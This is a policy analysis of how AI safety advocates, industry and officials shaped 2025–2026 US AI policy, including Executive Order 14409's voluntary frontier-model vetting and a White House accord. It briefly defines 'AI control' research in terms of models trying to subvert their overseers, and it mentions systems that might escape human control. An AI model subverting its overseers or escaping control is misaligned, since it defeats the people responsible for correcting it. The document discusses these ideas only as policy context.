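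The plan recommended that every institution with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. Biden's order had introduced a similar rule, but the plan added that the government should enforce it instead of relying on voluntary assurances. RAND's Jeff Alstott, a borderline safety advocate, had proposed the general idea in 2023, when he asked the Senate for mandatory screening. But the plan's immediate source was probably Trump's May 2025 order on biological research, which told officials to revise the screening rules and add penalties. That order mainly targeted risky experiments on viruses, which many Republicans blame for the Covid-19 pandemic.

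The plan's passage on research looks most like the work of safety advocates. It proposed a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and robustness. Safety researchers use "AI control" to mean ways of getting safe work out of a model even if the model is trying to subvert its overseers. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, popularised the term in late 2023. The plan may use it in that sense or in its ordinary one. The plan's stated reason for the programme was military, that nobody can rely on an AI system in defence if its behaviour is unpredictable. The only evidence of safety advocates' influence is that the passage matches their ideas.

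Dean Ball, then an adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the plan's main staff drafter. He had publicly opposed SB 1047, so he is unlikely to have copied a safety group's text, but he followed the technical research closely and knew about interpretability without needing to hear of it from a lobbyist. It is unclear whether he or his colleagues took any of the three passages from a comment.

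At least two organisations have studied the comments as a whole. IAPP found that concerned individuals had written the vast majority. It focused on the roughly 755 from companies, non-profits, universities and other bodies, compared the plan's recommendations with them, and sorted the recommendations into two categories. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 comments and built a searchable database of them.

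Both projects can help show whether a group asked for something before the plan appeared. But with so many comments, almost any recommendation in the plan probably matches an earlier request from somebody.

The comments are also an imperfect record of what their writers wanted. Just Security describes companies and think tanks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as advising on how to keep America ahead without stifling innovation, which were the terms the White House had set. A group that softened its requests to suit a hostile reader would appear more successful than it was. The Future of Life Institute softened its requests less. It asked for mandatory off-switches on advanced systems and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, and the plan contains neither.

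The three passages also assigned work to federal agencies and set conditions for people who take federal money, but none restricted what AI companies could release.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long, and much of it is about protecting the government's own computers. The order also gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily to coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm the ones they find and distribute patches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

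Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model next.

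In the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to those other trusted partners, not to its public release as news reports usually said, so the public might wait considerably longer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for choosing the partners.

Biden's reporting rules used a computing-power threshold to decide which models they covered. The new order instead tests what a model can do, but only in one field. It does not mention biological weapons, self-replication or models that deceive their developers. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from making AI safe to making it secure. Officials have classified the test, so outsiders can't tell whether computing power is still a criterion. Ball, who had left the government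 by then, joked that officials kept the test secret to hide their failure to agree on anything better than a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The last sentence of section 3 provides that nothing in the section is to be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but the sentence doesn't stop this president or a later one from creating a licence under another law. Several reports overstated the limit by calling it a ban on licensing.

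The government soon used other powers. Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, officials issued a directive restricting access to the company's technology, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out of the voluntary scheme might also be at a disadvantage in bidding for government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

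### The draft that Trump refused to sign

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

The draft then leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The signed order is nearly identical, except that it cuts the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30, involves the standards institute NIST through the Commerce Secretary, and tidies some phrases. The draft already had the test, the clearinghouse, the voluntary form and the sentence on licensing.

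Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits much of the order's mildness to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March but still advised him. One unnamed source said that Sacks secured the 30-day window, the voluntary form and the limit to advanced models. A source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the sentence on licensing.

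The leaked draft already included the voluntary form and the sentence on licensing, so if Sacks won them, he did so before 21 May, when he was still trying to stop the order. Only the shorter window dates from after the cancelled ceremony. Sacks could have secured that change, since he discussed the order with Trump and White House staff on 1 June, the day before the signing. But the claim depends on one anonymous person, who may be an ally of Sacks given how much they know about his successes.

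Officials appear to have dropped the option of a compulsory review in about two weeks. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials were considering a formal government review of new models, though some wanted only early access, without a power to block releases. Companies began receiving details of the draft order on 19 May, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, and by then the review was voluntary.

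Sacks may be the reason the order was voluntary, but legal limits may also explain it. On 5 May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably had no power to make companies submit their models for vetting. The most likely basis was the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rules. In their view, the act's powers to collect information were meant for checking industrial supply chains and did not allow the government to compel a company to hand over a model. If government lawyers agreed, the order would have been voluntary no matter who advised Trump.

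Who persuaded Trump to cancel the ceremony is also disputed. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the three had persuaded the White House, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk called the story false. According to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), he said that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg's call came afterwards. These denials are consistent with calls on Thursday morning if Trump had already decided by then. Sacks's role is better supported, because several outlets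 described his objections in detail. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

The origin of the 30-day figure is less clear. The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors* says that companies had wanted 14 days, but the outlet is partisan and gives no source for the number, so the claim needs confirmation. Ball and Frazier had proposed two or three weeks. Thirty days may have been a compromise between such proposals and the original 90 days.

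### Mythos and the officials who reacted to it

The administration began work on the order after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network with some reliability, a task that would take a human about 20 hours. This supported Anthropic's account of the model's abilities, which some people dismissed as publicity.

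Officials named Mythos as the reason. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in early May that Mythos was the first of its kind and that it was "incumbent on us to build a system", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had already called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model, according to WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

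Bessent's involvement could explain why the order put the Treasury in charge of a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. Such a clearinghouse would normally belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or to NIST, and an industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the choice reflects Bessent's "outsized" role in AI policy after Mythos, and names him as part of a faction that wanted the order signed. No document shows that Bessent or his staff wrote the clause, but few people outside the Treasury would have thought of giving it this job, which suggests that the clause came from officials.

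Alarm over Mythos explains why the White House acted in the spring of 2026, but it explains the particular clauses less well. The same alarm could have led to a mandatory review, which officials briefly considered, or only to a programme to protect government networks.

### The companies' part

The companies had more documented access to the drafters than anyone else outside government. In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. After the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft welcomed the order. None of them is on record as supplying text for it.

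The AI industry did not have a single position. Two leading developers supported a draft that Sacks was attacking in the industry's name. They had less to lose because they already gave the government early access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department extended its voluntary testing programme to more companies, including Google. The order's provision for pre-release access largely continued this practice and added the NSA.

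Those 2024 agreements indirectly link the 2026 text to safety advocates. When the institute signed them, its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had founded the non-profit that METR grew out of. People from that background helped to make pre-release testing normal, and Trump's officials inherited the arrangement. This doesn't show that Christiano or METR was involved in the 2026 text. The agreements also continued a promise that companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023.

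Anthropic is an unlikely secret author because its relations with the administration were poor at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", and they were in court. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could use the NSA's discretion over covered models against companies like Anthropic.

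### Whether advocates shaped any clause

An unnamed source told Axios that the May draft was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the remark to Sacks, but Axios did not identify the speaker. The remark is weak evidence of who was behind the draft, because the speaker wanted to stop it.

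The best-documented outside request was a letter of 18 May, organised by the conservative group Humans First and signed by more than 60 Trump allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon. The signatories asked Trump for compulsory testing and government approval of dangerous models before release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. One of them, Jason Van Beek, came from the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

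| | Ball and Frazier, 5 May | Humans First letter, 18 May | Leaked May draft | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government approval | Not needed | Needed | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Early access | Two or three weeks before general release | No period given | Up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
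| Dangers | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, manipulation of markets | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| How to judge a model | Published tests by CAISI | Not specified | Classified test; NSA decides | Classified test; NSA decides |

The letter can't be the origin of the vetting scheme, because officials had been discussing one with companies since April. Trump also declined, in the final sentence of section 3, to authorise the letter's main demand, government approval. The letter might have helped to revive the order after 21 May by showing Trump that some of his supporters wanted more regulation than he was offering. But Axios mentioned no advocacy group in its account of the final negotiations, only White House staff, Sacks, Trump and the technology industry.

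Ball and Frazier have a better claim to the voluntary scheme because their article appeared about two weeks before companies saw the draft. Frazier later described section 3 as similar to their proposal, and it is, although he was judging his own idea. But they wanted a civilian agency to run published tests, and the order put an intelligence agency in charge of a secret test. They were also responding to reports that a review was already under discussion. Neither man worked for a safety advocate. Ball was at the free-market Mercatus Center, and Frazier was at the Abundance Institute and the University of Texas.

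Ball called the signed order a mistake that prepared the way for licensing. He also called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent within the Admin", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* by the blogger thezvi. He was talking about officials, who may listen to outside groups. Ball had been an adviser in the same White House and would be better placed than most to know, but he did not name any group.

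No public evidence links a safety advocate to a specific clause of the order. A documented request for pre-release access came too late to influence the order and asked for something stronger. The clearinghouse, the classified test and the shorter window don't closely match anything safety groups are known to have wanted. A memorandum Trump issued on 5 June sounds more like them, calling for national-security agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but military commanders would want the same of any weapon.

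### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. Some states could also lose federal broadband money under the order. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained in place. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury.

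In the order, Trump asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, but to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure, and on the states' own use of AI. These exceptions limit only the proposal to Congress, so they don't prevent the task force from suing over such rules.

Of the exceptions, child safety had the most organised support. State attorneys general from both parties and conservative family groups had resisted federal pre-emption for months, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. It is unclear who proposed each exception. None covers catastrophic risk, the subject on which safety advocates had worked hardest in the states. Trump made no concession to advocates who opposed pre-emption and wanted state safety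 laws left alone.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026).

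The accord is a set of voluntary promises rather than a law, and the government can't fine or sue a company for breaking it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that the accord could still matter in court, because such promises can shape what judges and juries expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed.

That day Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which is easy to confuse with the accord. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports the accord as a separate document, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order places no duties on companies, but it requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted that definition, it could change the reach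 of existing laws.

Safety advocates had requested outside audits since 2024, so the accord's auditor matches one of their requests. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported compulsory audits in Illinois, and promising to hire an auditor was a small concession once a state required one. Around the time of the June order, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also called for a federal law requiring third-party audits and protecting whistleblowers. It is unclear who proposed the accord's auditor. Because companies, legislators and advocates all supported audits, the match is almost no evidence of which of them influenced the White House.

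Trump does not appear to have signed another executive order on AI since then. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the dangers of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that under its charter, the group will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. California and New York already require reports of some such incidents. The charter lists Sacks as an outside participant.
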